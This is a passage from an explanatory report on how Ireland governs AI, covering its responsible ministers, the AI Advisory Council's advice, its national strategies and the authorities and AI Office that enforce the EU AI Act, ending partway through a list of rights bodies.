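# Ireland's AI ministers, AI Advisory Council and supervision of the EU AI Act

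## Who in the Irish government is responsible for AI, and what does EU law leave for Ireland to decide?

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment ("the Department"), Ireland's ministry for business and jobs, is mainly responsible for artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Its minister, Peter Burke, sits in the cabinet. Niamh Smyth, a Minister of State under Burke, is the first Irish minister with AI in her job title. The AI Advisory Council, a volunteer body, gives the government outside advice.

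The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and applies directly in every member state. Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 ("the 2026 Act"), enacted in July 2026, provides the national bodies and procedures for enforcing it. Existing regulators do most of the supervising, each in its own sector, and a new AI Office of Ireland coordinates them.

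### What a Minister of State can and cannot do

The Irish Constitution limits the Government (the cabinet) to fifteen members. Ministers of State are junior ministers who are not among the fifteen. The Government appoints them on the nomination of the Taoiseach (the prime minister) and assigns them to departments, usually with a named area of responsibility.

Legal powers belong to the cabinet minister. Under a 1977 Act, the Government can delegate some of them to a Minister of State, a junior minister, if the cabinet minister asks. The cabinet minister still holds those powers, supervises how the junior minister uses them and answers for them to the Dáil, the lower house of parliament.

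On 19 February 2025, within weeks of her appointment, Smyth told the Dáil that the Department would lead on putting the EU AI Act into effect in Ireland, but that Burke, the cabinet minister, would bring the memorandum on how to do it to the Government. The exchange is in the official record of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament), *Maximising Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The cabinet bases its decision on this kind of memorandum. A junior minister can shape one and defend it in the chamber, but needs the cabinet minister to submit it. The 2026 Act also gives its ministerial powers, including one to direct the AI Office, to the cabinet minister.

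In practice the junior post has mostly been about persuading businesses to use AI and about speaking for Ireland abroad.

### Three holders of the junior post

Robert Troy was responsible for AI from July 2020 as Minister of State for Trade Promotion, Digital and Company Regulation. Ireland's first national AI strategy came out in 2021, during his term. He resigned in August 2022 and Dara Calleary replaced him. The title soon changed to Minister of State for Trade Promotion and Digital Transformation.

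Calleary spent a good deal of his time on AI, although that title did not mention it. In November 2023 he represented Ireland at the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The Irish Times' *Global AI safety summit publishes Bletchley Declaration* (2023) reported that Ireland was one of 28 countries behind the summit's declaration. During his term, the government also set up the AI Advisory Council and, in November 2024, refreshed the national strategy.

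Smyth followed on 29 January 2025 as Minister of State for Trade Promotion, Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's biography, *Niamh Smyth*, dates the appointment to February and describes her as the State's first minister with a designated AI portfolio. Her background is in the arts rather than technology, with degrees in art and design and in curatorial studies. Before taking office she chaired the parliamentary committee on media, arts and sport, and led its investigation into payments at RTÉ, the public broadcaster.

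The title was the same in October 2026, when the Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an 'AI-ready nation'* (2026) gave it in full. Smyth still held the post the following month, promoting Ireland as a future leader in "applied and trustworthy" AI at a digital summit in Tallinn, according to the same newspaper's *Harness AI* (2026).

### What Smyth has said

The Dáil statement of February 2025 is the fullest early account of Smyth's priorities, and most of it concerns adoption. The government wanted at least 75% of enterprises to be using cloud computing, AI and data analytics by 2030. The share of enterprises using AI had risen from 8% in 2023 to 14.9% in 2024, which Smyth called promising but not enough. To speed up adoption, the state had doubled a digital grant for small firms to €5,000 and opened it to any business with up to 50 employees. The grant covered up to half of what a firm spent.

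Smyth said the EU's rules would apply only to systems that could pose high risks, and that the "vast majority" would face no requirements. The Department's script of the debate, Smyth (2025), *Statement by the Minister for Trade Promotion, AI and Digital Transformation*, also includes a closing speech that says Ireland's interest lies in "the closest possible regulatory convergence between the EU and US" on AI and digital technology. The speech promises that Ireland will resource its enforcement of the EU AI Act as well as it has resourced Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator that oversees online platforms.

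Smyth's language on jobs has shifted. In February 2025 the ambition was for AI to empower workers without replacing them. Later that year, she told the Oireachtas committee on AI that it would be foolish not to admit that the technology will displace jobs, though she could not say how many, as The Journal reported in *Minister says Irish jobs will be lost to AI*. In response to that uncertainty, she pointed to a planned "AI Observatory", which would collect data on where jobs would be lost and how to soften the losses. By October 2026, in The Irish Times' *'AI Minister' Niamh Smyth* (2026), she was "cautiously optimistic" about AI but expected it to affect people's work because in various areas "it won't take as many humans".

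The main criticism of Smyth's approach also came from the committee hearing, where Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats TD (member of the Dáil), argued that the minister's commitments were overwhelmingly about helping business and offered little on managing risk. Gibney pointed to the government's own expectation, in its strategy, that the EU AI Act would place "few, or no, obligations on most businesses who use AI". Smyth replied that the Act protects citizens through its risk-based approach, and that it was too early to say whether Ireland would add domestic rules on the use of AI.

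The February speech gives Gibney some support, since more than half of its passage on regulation is about how the Act spares small firms. In Smyth's defence, an enterprise department exists to promote enterprise, and the protective duties are set by EU law, which an Irish junior minister cannot loosen. But a minister can affect how seriously the state enforces them. At the hearing, Paul Murphy of People Before Profit asked about workers at Covalen, an Irish outsourcing firm, who had to write prompts about suicide and self-harm to test Meta's AI. Smyth did not know the story. She said such treatment "wouldn't be acceptable here in Ireland", and Murphy pointed out that it was happening in Ireland. Smyth promised to come back to him.

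Smyth named the creative industries as her own biggest worry. "We don't want their work stolen, used or scraped," she told the committee.

### Other ministers with a share

A lot of AI policy lies outside the Department. When Murphy raised data centres' electricity use, Smyth said that was a question for the energy department. The Minister for Public Expenditure, Infrastructure, Public Service Reform and Digitalisation is responsible for the use of AI in the public service. Jack Chambers took up that cabinet post in January 2025. Online safety and the media regulator come under the Minister for Culture, Communications and Sport.

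Until late 2026 no minister had the specific job of coordinating these areas at cabinet level. In October the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, brought forward plans for a Cabinet committee on the regulation and impact of AI that he would chair, as The Irish Times reported in *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). Cabinet committees prepare decisions for the full Government and work through disputes between departments. The new committee therefore shifts some influence over AI policy from the Department towards the Taoiseach, at least on questions that involve more than one department.

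In mid-November, for example, ministers were due to discuss a paper on using AI to cut waiting times and improve public services. According to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026), the paper argued that AI should prompt a rethink of how government works.

### The EU presidency and the Dublin summit

From July to December 2026, Ireland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. The country holding the presidency runs the meetings and negotiates with the European Parliament on behalf of the other governments. The most important item for AI was the Digital Omnibus, a package to "simplify" the EU's digital rules. Ireland was chairing the last stages of those talks in October, according to *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society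 Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026).

The most visible item was the International AI Summit, which the Department organised at the Royal Dublin Society on 14 October. Its theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", according to *International AI Summit*, an event page from the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union. The government launched a startup incubator, the Cabinet committee and a "Dublin Declaration" on AI at the summit, as Carolan (2026) reported in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*. Martin also announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace, but maintained that AI would not displace public service workers, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). Opposition TDs had been asking for a similar forum since at least the Dáil debate of February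 2025, when one speaker recalled Sinn Féin's proposal for a forum on AI and the surveillance of workers.

Much of the criticism concerned the guest list. Attendance was by invitation, and executives from companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had the prominent speaking slots. The organisers added one trade union representative in the final weeks, after TDs challenged the minister in charge at a committee hearing. The state put €341,000 from its presidency budget into the event, and two state agencies also contributed, but the government did not disclose how much they gave. Several people at the summit told Carolan they saw it as mostly a national branding exercise.

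The Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence is a statement of shared aims, which Smyth signed for Ireland. Its signatories promise to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help European organisations keep control of their data. In the column *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, Kitson (2026) objected that the text never defines sovereignty or names whom Europe depends on, and that Italy and Spain were missing from the signature pages. Kitson also noted that after signing, Smyth introduced the president of Microsoft as keynote speaker. About 88% of Irish data-centre capacity is in very large facilities on nine sites, and the government's consultants give only American companies as examples of operators.

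This tension in Irish policy predates the summit. In November 2025, nine months after telling the Dáil that Ireland wanted the closest possible convergence with the US, Smyth signed a European declaration on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) reconciled the two positions by saying that sovereignty does not mean isolation or protectionism. That may be workable, but it is vague enough to fit almost any decision on who builds and owns the infrastructure.

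Martin took up AI safety more than Smyth did. In September 2026 he endorsed a joint declaration at the United Nations calling for greater oversight of advanced AI models (NewsIreland.EU, *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands*, 2026). On 13 November he hosted the EU's heads of government in Dublin for their first dedicated discussion of AI. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had called the meeting, so it was not strictly an Irish presidency event. The guest speakers were Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent voice on AI's dangers (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, 2026).

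The results were mainly about money. The leaders called for more investment, and the European Commission's president spoke of mobilising around €30 billion for seven very large computing centres. Disputes over the next EU budget had been holding up that plan. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported only that Costa stressed the importance of supervision and that the EU would return to it in February 2027.

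### What EU law fixes and what it leaves open

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so under the EU treaties it is binding in every member state, including on companies in Ireland, without any national law. But Ireland needed its own legislation to enforce the Act, which involves inspections, investigations and fines.

The duties depend on risk:

- **Prohibited practices**, such as social scoring, are banned outright.
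- **High-risk AI systems** are those in uses or products that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or rights, such as recruitment or medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and assess the system against the rules before selling it.
- **Transparency duties** cover things like chatbots, whose users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes, which need a label.
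- **Everything else** carries almost no duties. This is the "vast majority" of Smyth's Dáil speech.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use and acts against breaches. Each state also needs at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. Both kinds are "competent authorities" under the Act and must work independently, with adequate staff and money. One market surveillance authority must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states.

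Within those limits, Ireland can create one AI regulator or spread the work over many, and it writes its own procedures and penalty rules under ceilings that the Act sets. It can also decide to what extent public bodies can be fined. Ireland also has an unusual exemption. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, some of the Act's limits on biometric and predictive systems in policing do not bind it where it has stayed out of the related EU rules on police and criminal justice.

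Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. It does this through its own AI Office, which is separate from Ireland's. According to the Act's preamble, the aim is to pool scarce expertise at EU level.

The location of a developer's European headquarters therefore does not matter here as it does in data protection, where the Irish regulator leads on many of the largest technology companies because their EU base is in Ireland. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit 2026* says that eight of the leading providers of foundation models have their main EU establishment in the country. Irish authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over those companies when one of their own cases requires it. They also supervise high-risk products that other firms build on the models.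 If the same company makes both the model and the product, the Commission's AI Office can also intervene.

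## What have the national AI strategy and the AI Advisory Council produced?

Ireland has had three government plans for AI: a national strategy in 2021, a refresh of it in 2024, and a combined digital and AI strategy in February 2026. The AI Advisory Council grew out of a commitment in the first plan. The council published its main recommendations a year before the third plan, so readers can check how much of its advice the government took up.

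### The 2021 strategy

Micheál Martin, then as now Taoiseach, and Robert Troy, the junior minister for digital policy, launched *AI – Here for Good* on 8 July 2021, according to ADAPT's *Irelands National AI Strategy in a European Context* (2021). ADAPT is an Irish research centre for AI and digital content.

Oralytics' *Ireland AI Strategy (2021)* lists the strategy's eight strands in three groups. The first group, on public trust, covered AI's place in society and its governance. The second covered the use of AI by businesses and in public services. The third covered what the government called "enablers": research, skills, infrastructure and implementation of the strategy. The Government of Ireland's *Progress Report on implementation of the National AI Strategy* gives three principles behind the strategy: a human-centred approach, openness to innovation, and good governance.

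At the launch, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced one of the more concrete commitments, an AI ambassador who would explain the technology to the public and to businesses. The best-known numerical targets, which come from the government's wider digital strategy, are the 75% target for business technology that Smyth cited in the Dáil and a target for 90% of small and medium-sized firms to have at least basic digital capability by 2030.

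In August 2023 the government published a progress report. By then it had appointed the ambassador and set up a forum where businesses and officials discuss digital technology. But ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and the EU was negotiating the AI Act. eolas Magazine, an Irish public affairs magazine, concluded that the strategy would probably need an overhaul.

### The 2024 refresh

The government published the refreshed strategy in November 2024. The Department of Enterprise's *Ireland’s National AI Strategy* (2024) attributes the refresh to large changes in AI technology and regulation since 2021. Chatbots had put general-purpose AI within reach of any business, and the EU AI Act had come into force in August 2024.

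The refresh kept the original vision and seven of the eight strands, dropping the one on implementing the strategy. For most actions, it names the departments or agencies responsible but gives no deadline, which makes it hard to tell when an action is late.

The new actions included a study of AI's effects on the main sectors of the economy, an awareness campaign for small firms, a "safe space" where civil servants could try out AI tools, and a National AI Research Nexus to bring the country's research centres together. The government also promised a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI products under supervision and get help with the rules.

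Some public bodies were already using AI. The tax authority, for example, had an internal tool that let staff ask questions in ordinary language about more than 1,500 tax and duty manuals. Around 500 of the several hundred thousand public servants had received AI training by then.

### The 2026 strategy

The government had agreed to update its digital and AI strategy during 2025, according to the Government of Ireland's *Updated National Digital Strategy 2025*. It published the new strategy slightly late, on 18 February 2026. The strategy covers broadband, cyber security, online safety and digital public services as well as AI.

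*Digital Ireland*, the Department of the Taoiseach's new strategy, says it builds on *AI – Here for Good* and does not formally withdraw the older documents, but in practice it has replaced them. It has 90 deliverables, each with a lead department and a timeline, although many of the timelines are just "ongoing". The Taoiseach's department now drives implementation and reports to a Cabinet committee on the economy. The Department of Enterprise still leads much of the AI work, including the AI Office and the sandbox.

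Other plans include an AI advisory unit for public bodies, an AI strategy for healthcare and an online platform for AI courses. A national supercomputer, CASPIr, is due in 2027. It will be a mid-range machine that can handle small-scale AI training but is far less powerful than the systems leading AI developers use.

The government also became more worried about jobs between the two documents. In 2024 it cited studies suggesting that AI would affect about a third of Irish employment, and stressed that AI would often complement workers. In 2026 it cited research that classed 63% of employment as exposed to AI. It acknowledged a risk of displacement and said women and younger workers were more likely to be in exposed roles. The two figures come from different studies, so they do not show that exposure doubled.

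### Promises and results

Comparing some of the earlier commitments with the 2026 strategy gives a mixed picture:

| Commitment | Year of promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI ambassador | 2021 | The government appointed Patricia Scanlon in 2022 |
| Guidelines for AI in the public service | 2024 | Published in 2025 |
| AI regulatory sandbox | 2024 | Not yet open in February 2026; first phase due that year |
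| National AI Research Nexus | 2024 | Not among the 90 deliverables, which instead include a large AI research centre |
| Options for expanding CeADAR, the national centre for applied AI | 2024 | €50 million over five years for state technology centres, with CeADAR one of two priorities |
| AI awareness campaign for small firms | 2024 | Promised again, for early 2026 |

The government met two of its more visible deadlines in 2026, appointing the AI Office's board by August and holding the Dublin summit in October.

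The target for AI use by firms is much further off. In 2024, 14.9% of Irish firms used AI, slightly above the EU average of 13.5%. Reaching 75% by 2030 would mean adding about ten percentage points every year, compared with seven in 2024. That year, 51% of large firms used AI but only 12% of small ones, and most firms are small. *Ireland's Digital Roadmap to 2030*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, lists AI adoption among the areas where Ireland needs to speed up.

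The target may be easier to meet than it looks, because under the EU decision it comes from, a firm counts if it uses any one of cloud computing, AI or data analytics. The government's progress table measures each separately. Cloud use alone was already at 53.1%.

It is also hard to tell how much the strategy contributed to the increase. Cheap generative AI tools spread across Europe in the same period, and many Irish firms would have started using them without a grant or an awareness campaign.

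### From one ambassador to a council

Scanlon, the AI ambassador, worked at Bell Labs and IBM before founding SoapBox Labs, which makes speech recognition technology for children. During Scanlon's term, the government decided it wanted a wider group of experts and asked for volunteers. A minister told the Oireachtas (2023) that several hundred people had applied by October 2023.

The AI Advisory Council first met in January 2024, with Scanlon as chair and 13 other members. Its tasks are to answer specific requests from the government, advise on topics it chooses itself, and explain AI to the public. As part of that public role, members took part in hundreds of talks, interviews and other events in roughly the first ten months.

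The Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government* sets out the Council's terms. Members are unpaid, serve as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, and meet at least three times a year. Their advice goes to a Cabinet committee on the economy, or directly to a minister who asks for it. The terms do not require the government to reply.

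After a second call for applicants in November 2024, two members left and three joined, bringing the total to 15. The Department of Enterprise's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* gives their backgrounds. Seven came from business, including a lawyer at OpenAI and the head of AI policy for Amazon Web Services in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Six were academics, in fields from computing to law and economics. The other two were a partner at a law firm and a former head of communications at Fórsa, a large trade union.

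The Council's initial two-year term ended in January 2026. In its new strategy the following month, the government still asked the Council to help Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, update its classification of online harms to take account of AI. By August, however, the Law Society of Ireland's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland’s AI Office* was describing Deirdre Ahern, a law professor, and Alan Smeaton, a computing professor, as former members. Both had just joined the AI Office's board. It is unclear whether the government has renewed the Council or whether Scanlon still chairs it.

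### What the Council advised, and what the government did

As of March 2026, the Government of Ireland's *AI Advisory Council Advice Papers* listed four reports: recommendations from February 2025 and longer papers on education, the creative sector and facial recognition. The recommendations cover those three subjects as well as jobs, the AI industry and infrastructure. They do not discuss dangers from the most capable models, such as their use in cyberattacks or a loss of human control. This may be because the European Commission, not Ireland, supervises the companies that make those models.

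The government has mostly acted on advice that fitted its existing plans. It has done less where the advice pointed towards new legislation.

**Jobs and skills.** The AI Advisory Council was confident that AI would change which skills employers want, and thought the pace could be unprecedented. But it said nobody yet knew how AI would affect total employment or the distribution of income. Because few Irish firms used AI and unemployment was low, early warning signs might not show up in the usual data. The Council therefore asked the government to fund a public "AI Observatory" with real-time data on jobs, skills, investment and public attitudes.

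Smyth later took up the idea, and the government has since split it into two observatories. A National Skills Observatory, due in 2026, will track the labour market, and an Observatory for Business AI Readiness, due in early 2027, will collect data on how firms use AI. The second would arrive two years after the Council asked for it, which is slow for something meant to give early warning. The strategy presents both mainly as sources of information for the government, while the Council wanted workers and educators to be able to use the data as well.

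On the AI industry, the Council wanted a single AI Office to coordinate AI policy across all departments. It also proposed a start-up campus, panels of outside experts to speed up funding decisions, and sandboxes for several sectors at once.

The government announced an AI Office later in 2025. Of the government's decisions, this one most closely matches the Council's advice, but the EU AI Act already required Ireland to have a single point of contact, so some kind of central body was likely anyway. The Office's role is also narrower than the Council described. It coordinates regulators and promotes responsible use of AI, while the Taoiseach's department coordinates the overall strategy. The first phase of the sandbox will be aimed at start-ups and small firms.

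The AI Advisory Council thought Ireland could host data centres that run AI models rather than train them, but only if it first dealt with its shortage of clean energy and grid capacity. It proposed an "AI Energy Council" to find the bottlenecks and lead a public discussion that would include nuclear power. The government published a plan for large energy users in January 2026, but an AI Energy Council is not among the national AI strategy's deliverables.

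The Council also suggested that Ireland seek a change in EU law so that public bodies could give preferential access to valuable public data to AI firms that are from Ireland or the EU, or that do significant research there.

**Education.** Students and teachers were already using generative AI, and not everyone was comfortable with how quickly it was spreading. The Council called for consistent guidance for every level of education, updated as the technology changes, and training for teachers. It also wanted free, secure AI tools for all teachers and students, so that access would not depend on money, and better support for Irish-medium schools.

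The government has made progress on guidance. Schools have an official document, which the education department plans to keep revising, and higher education has a separate framework. Toolkits and training materials for teachers are also planned. But none of the 90 deliverables includes free AI tools. The Council had also asked for a national conversation about AI in education, involving parents, teachers and students, but the one the government is planning for 2027 is about AI in research.

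In its advice on the creative sector, the Council saw AI as both a useful tool for artists and a threat to their income. It asked the government to help artists adopt the technology and to consider whether copyright and licensing law could deal with it. The Council was also concerned about the cloning of anyone's voice, image or likeness, and recommended considering a specific law against making deepfakes of people without their consent.

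The 2026 strategy is narrower. It includes a campaign to help people report AI-generated intimate images and a commitment to discuss the EU's list of banned AI practices with the Commission. Neither would stop someone from cloning an actor's voice for an advertisement. The deliverables include neither a deepfake law nor a copyright review, even though Smyth has called the creative industries her biggest worry. EU law sets many of the relevant copyright rules, so Ireland has limited room to act alone, but the Council had asked it only to look at the question.

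**Facial recognition.** The Council did not say whether the Irish police, An Garda Síochána, should use facial recognition. It set conditions in case the government decided to allow it:

- An Act of the Oireachtas should state the legal basis, the permitted uses and how the police may compile the databases of faces.
- The state should have a dedicated procurement process for these systems, designed with AI experts.
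- Independent experts should test the software before the police buy or deploy it, in realistic Irish conditions and on all demographic groups.
- Independent auditors should check its use regularly.

The reasoning is that the technology can affect fundamental rights and that its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others. A system that does well in a vendor's tests may do worse on poor-quality street footage, or on people who were rare in its training data. Testing after purchase would come too late to influence the choice of system. The conditions are fairly demanding, and the third would probably delay any deployment. The 2026 strategy has no deliverable on police facial recognition, so the best measure of the advice's influence will be whether the conditions appear in policing legislation.

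### How independent is the Council?

The Council depends on the Department for its secretariat and its contact address, which is the Department's AI strategy mailbox. The Department's junior minister appointed the Council's members. Some of them work for companies with a direct interest in Irish AI policy, such as AWS, which operates data centres. The Council recommended that Ireland host more data centres for AI. A preference for firms that do significant research in Ireland or the EU could also benefit large American companies.

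The government responds that the Council provides expert advice and does not represent anyone. Members applied through an open call, serve as individuals and can choose their own topics. The people who know the most about AI often work for companies that build or sell it, so excluding them would deprive the Council of expertise.

That is a reasonable case for having industry members, but serving as an individual does not remove a conflict of interest. Members are also unpaid, so they still depend on their regular jobs. The February 2025 recommendations do not show who wrote each part, whether anyone disagreed, or whether members stepped aside when a topic affected their employer. Publishing that information would take little effort and would address much of the concern.

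The advice is somewhat reassuring because it includes a copyright review, a deepfake law and strict testing of facial recognition, which technology companies, or a department focused on business growth, would not obviously want. The Council also told the government that data-centre expansion had stalled because of grid constraints and dependence on fossil fuels. Still, most of the document is about adopting AI faster and attracting AI companies, which was already the Department's policy.

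## Which Irish authority supervises which AI system, and who coordinates them?

Fifteen authorities share responsibility for the EU AI Act in Ireland, and most of them are regulators that existed long before it. Which one supervises an AI system depends mainly on what the system is for. For example, the medical devices regulator supervises software that reads medical scans, and the Central Bank supervises a bank's credit-scoring model. The AI Office of Ireland, set up in July 2026, coordinates the fifteen authorities but does not supervise AI systems itself.

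### How the list grew to fifteen

In May 2024 the Department opened a public consultation on how to arrange the authorities that the EU AI Act requires. On 4 March 2025 the Government chose a "distributed model" over a single AI regulator. It named eight bodies and left the choice of coordinator for later. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing by parliament's researchers, describes these steps (Lynch and Davis, 2026).

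Burke signed the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* on 25 July 2025, a week before the EU deadline. The regulations gave legal roles to ten authorities: the original eight, the Minister for Enterprise and the Minister for Transport.

On 16 September 2025 Burke confirmed the designation of 15 authorities. Ireland was among the first six member states to reach this point, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025). But five of the 15 had not yet been designated in law. The Government had agreed in July to add them, and in June 2026 Lynch and Davis still described the amendment as in progress. The minister has since made the amendment through the Department's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which took effect on 31 July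 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. The 2026 Act lists all five as market surveillance authorities.

Because of the delay, the Workplace Relations Commission had no role under the EU AI Act until July 2025, although it was the obvious body to deal with the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, which has applied since that February.

### Who covers what

The body that already checks a product generally also supervises any AI built into it. The Department applies the same principle more widely, so an authority's new AI functions have to fit its existing remit. The table therefore gives the existing field of each of the five bodies added in 2026.

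| Authority | Role | AI systems or field |
|---|---|---|
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Competent authority and **notifying authority** | Approves assessment bodies for products such as toys, lifts, protective equipment and gas appliances |
| Minister for Transport | **Notifying authority** | Approves assessment bodies for recreational boats and cable cars |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Market surveillance and **notifying authority** | Medical devices and diagnostic tests |
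| Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) | Market surveillance and **notifying authority** | Radio equipment, including most wireless devices |
| Health and Safety Authority | Market surveillance | Industrial products such as lifts and pressure equipment |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) | Market surveillance | Consumer products such as toys |
| Marine Survey Office | Market surveillance | Recreational boats |
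| Commission for Railway Regulation | Market surveillance | Cable cars |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Market surveillance | High-risk AI in financial services, such as credit scoring |
| Data Protection Commission | Market surveillance | High-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Market surveillance, added 2026 | Broadcasting and online media |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Market surveillance, added 2026 | Energy and public water supply |
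| Health Service Executive (HSE) | Market surveillance, added 2026 | Public health services |
| National Transport Authority | Market surveillance, added 2026 | Public transport |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Market surveillance, added 2026 | Employment and workplace rights |

Changes in EU law can also alter an authority's remit. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules, so the Health and Safety Authority has less to supervise than under the original text.

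### The 2026 Act in parliament

The Government published a general scheme, or draft outline, of the legislation on 4 February 2026. An Oireachtas committee held four days of hearings on it between February and May. The full Bill followed in mid-June and reached the Dáil on 24 June, before the committee had published its report. Lynch and Davis finished their briefing the day before the Dáil debate and said they did not have time to compare other countries' systems in the detail they had planned.

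The Dáil completed the Bill's remaining stages on 30 June and the Seanad, the upper house, began debating it the next day, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). Both houses passed it without amendment, and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July. The Government was working towards an August deadline, but the timetable left TDs and senators about a month to consider the Bill's 139 sections.

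The February draft would have made the AI Office a market surveillance authority as well as the single point of contact (RPC, *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, 2026). The biggest change to the design before the debate was the removal of the market surveillance role from the published Bill (law firm William Fry, *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role*, 2026).

An argument for the change is that the Office assigns the independent adjudicators who hear cases that could end in a fine, so it would look bad if it also brought some of those cases. But Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority, and it is hard to see how the Office now meets that condition. The European Commission may not care much which body acts as the contact.

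### What the AI Office does

Section 9 of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) gives the Office these main functions:

- coordinating the competent authorities so that they apply the EU AI Act consistently
- helping them to cooperate, share information and run joint investigations
- giving them access to technical, legal and regulatory expertise
- promoting AI innovation and literacy
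- raising public awareness of AI and of people's rights under the EU AI Act
- advising the minister on request

Under section 42 the Office also took over from the minister as single point of contact. A company with a high-risk system will mostly deal with its sectoral regulator, so McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) is a little misleading when it calls the Office Ireland's effective "AI regulator".

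**The AI register.** Section 43 requires the Office to keep a register of prohibited AI practices found in Ireland, serious incidents involving high-risk systems, other incidents reportable under the EU AI Act, and high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. The register is closer to an incident log than to a list of the AI that Irish companies and public bodies use. It must be "secure and accessible", but the section does not explicitly require public access.

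Since September 2025 the authorities have met in a National AI Implementation Committee. Section 45 requires the Office to set up a permanent forum where the authorities can coordinate and exchange information.

Section 46 allows but does not require the Office to run one or more of the regulatory sandboxes that the government promised in 2024. The EU AI Act, however, obliges each member state to have at least one. The original deadline was August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus pushed it back. The minister can make regulations on who gets into a sandbox and on what terms. If a project uses personal data, the Office must involve the Data Protection Commission.

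### Leadership and resources

The Office was established on 31 July 2026. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, was previously executive director for education, innovation and AI at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. He had also worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the bodies he now has to coordinate. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) adds that he sits on a World Health Organization expert group on regulating AI for health. His experience is mostly in regulating professions, which is more useful for getting regulators to work together than for judging how a model behaves.

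Mary Doyle, a former deputy secretary general in the civil service, chairs the seven-member board. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) gives the other members:

- Deirdre Ahern and Alan Smeaton, the two professors who had served on the AI Advisory Council
- Michelle Kearney, an official in the Department who led the work of setting up the Office and also led on the Dublin summit
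- Siobhan Noble, chief data and AI officer at a financial services company
- Donal Rooney, an accountant and former chief financial officer
- Alessandra Sala, senior director of AI and data science at a digital media company

Board members with a material interest in a matter must disclose that interest, leave the meeting and not vote, and the minutes must record the disclosure. The AI Advisory Council's published advice lacks a formal safeguard of this kind.

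The Department announced the Office, its chief executive and its board, but did not give the Office's staff numbers or budget. That is a large omission, because coordination and shared expertise depend on having enough people. The Department also promised further legislation in autumn 2026 to deal with the Digital Omnibus and other remaining requirements.

Because the Office had only five months in 2026, the Act lets it cover that period and 2027 together in its first annual report, due by the end of June 2028. Its first strategy statement should come sooner, since the Office must prepare it "as soon as practicable".

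### How far the minister can direct the Office

Section 9(5) makes the Office "independent in the performance of its functions", subject to the rest of the Act. Section 11 lets the Minister for Enterprise direct it in writing to comply with government policy on AI. The Office must obey, and the minister must put a copy of the direction before both houses of the Oireachtas.

The minister cannot use this power on the functions of coordinating the authorities, helping them to cooperate and investigate jointly, or giving them access to expertise. The power also does not extend to Part 6 of the Act, which covers adjudication and fines.

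The minister can still direct the Office's work on innovation, AI literacy and public awareness, where it is reasonable for an elected government to set policy. On a plain reading, the minister could also give directions about the register, the sandbox and how the Office sorts complaints from the public. Directions about complaints are the hardest of these to justify. But a direction must concern government policy and go before parliament, so it would be poorly suited to interfering quietly in a single case. The Office must "have regard to" government policy even when it carries out its protected functions.

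Money and appointments probably matter more than formal directions. The minister decides each year how much to advance to the Office, with the public expenditure minister's consent, and both ministers must agree to its staff numbers and pay. Burke chose the first board directly, but later members will come through the Public Appointments Service, which recruits for state bodies. The minister can remove a member if necessary for the board to work effectively, but must first give reasons and hear the member's response.

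These controls make the Office's independence depend partly on a minister whose department also promotes business. Many Irish state bodies work under similar controls, and they are not evidence that anyone has put pressure on the Office. But outsiders will find its independence fairly hard to check, because freedom of information law covers only records about the Office's general administration.

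### The nine fundamental rights bodies

Separately from the 15 authorities, Ireland has named nine public bodies that protect fundamental rights where high-risk AI is in use:

- An Coimisiún Toghcháin (the Electoral Commission)
- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Data Protection Commission
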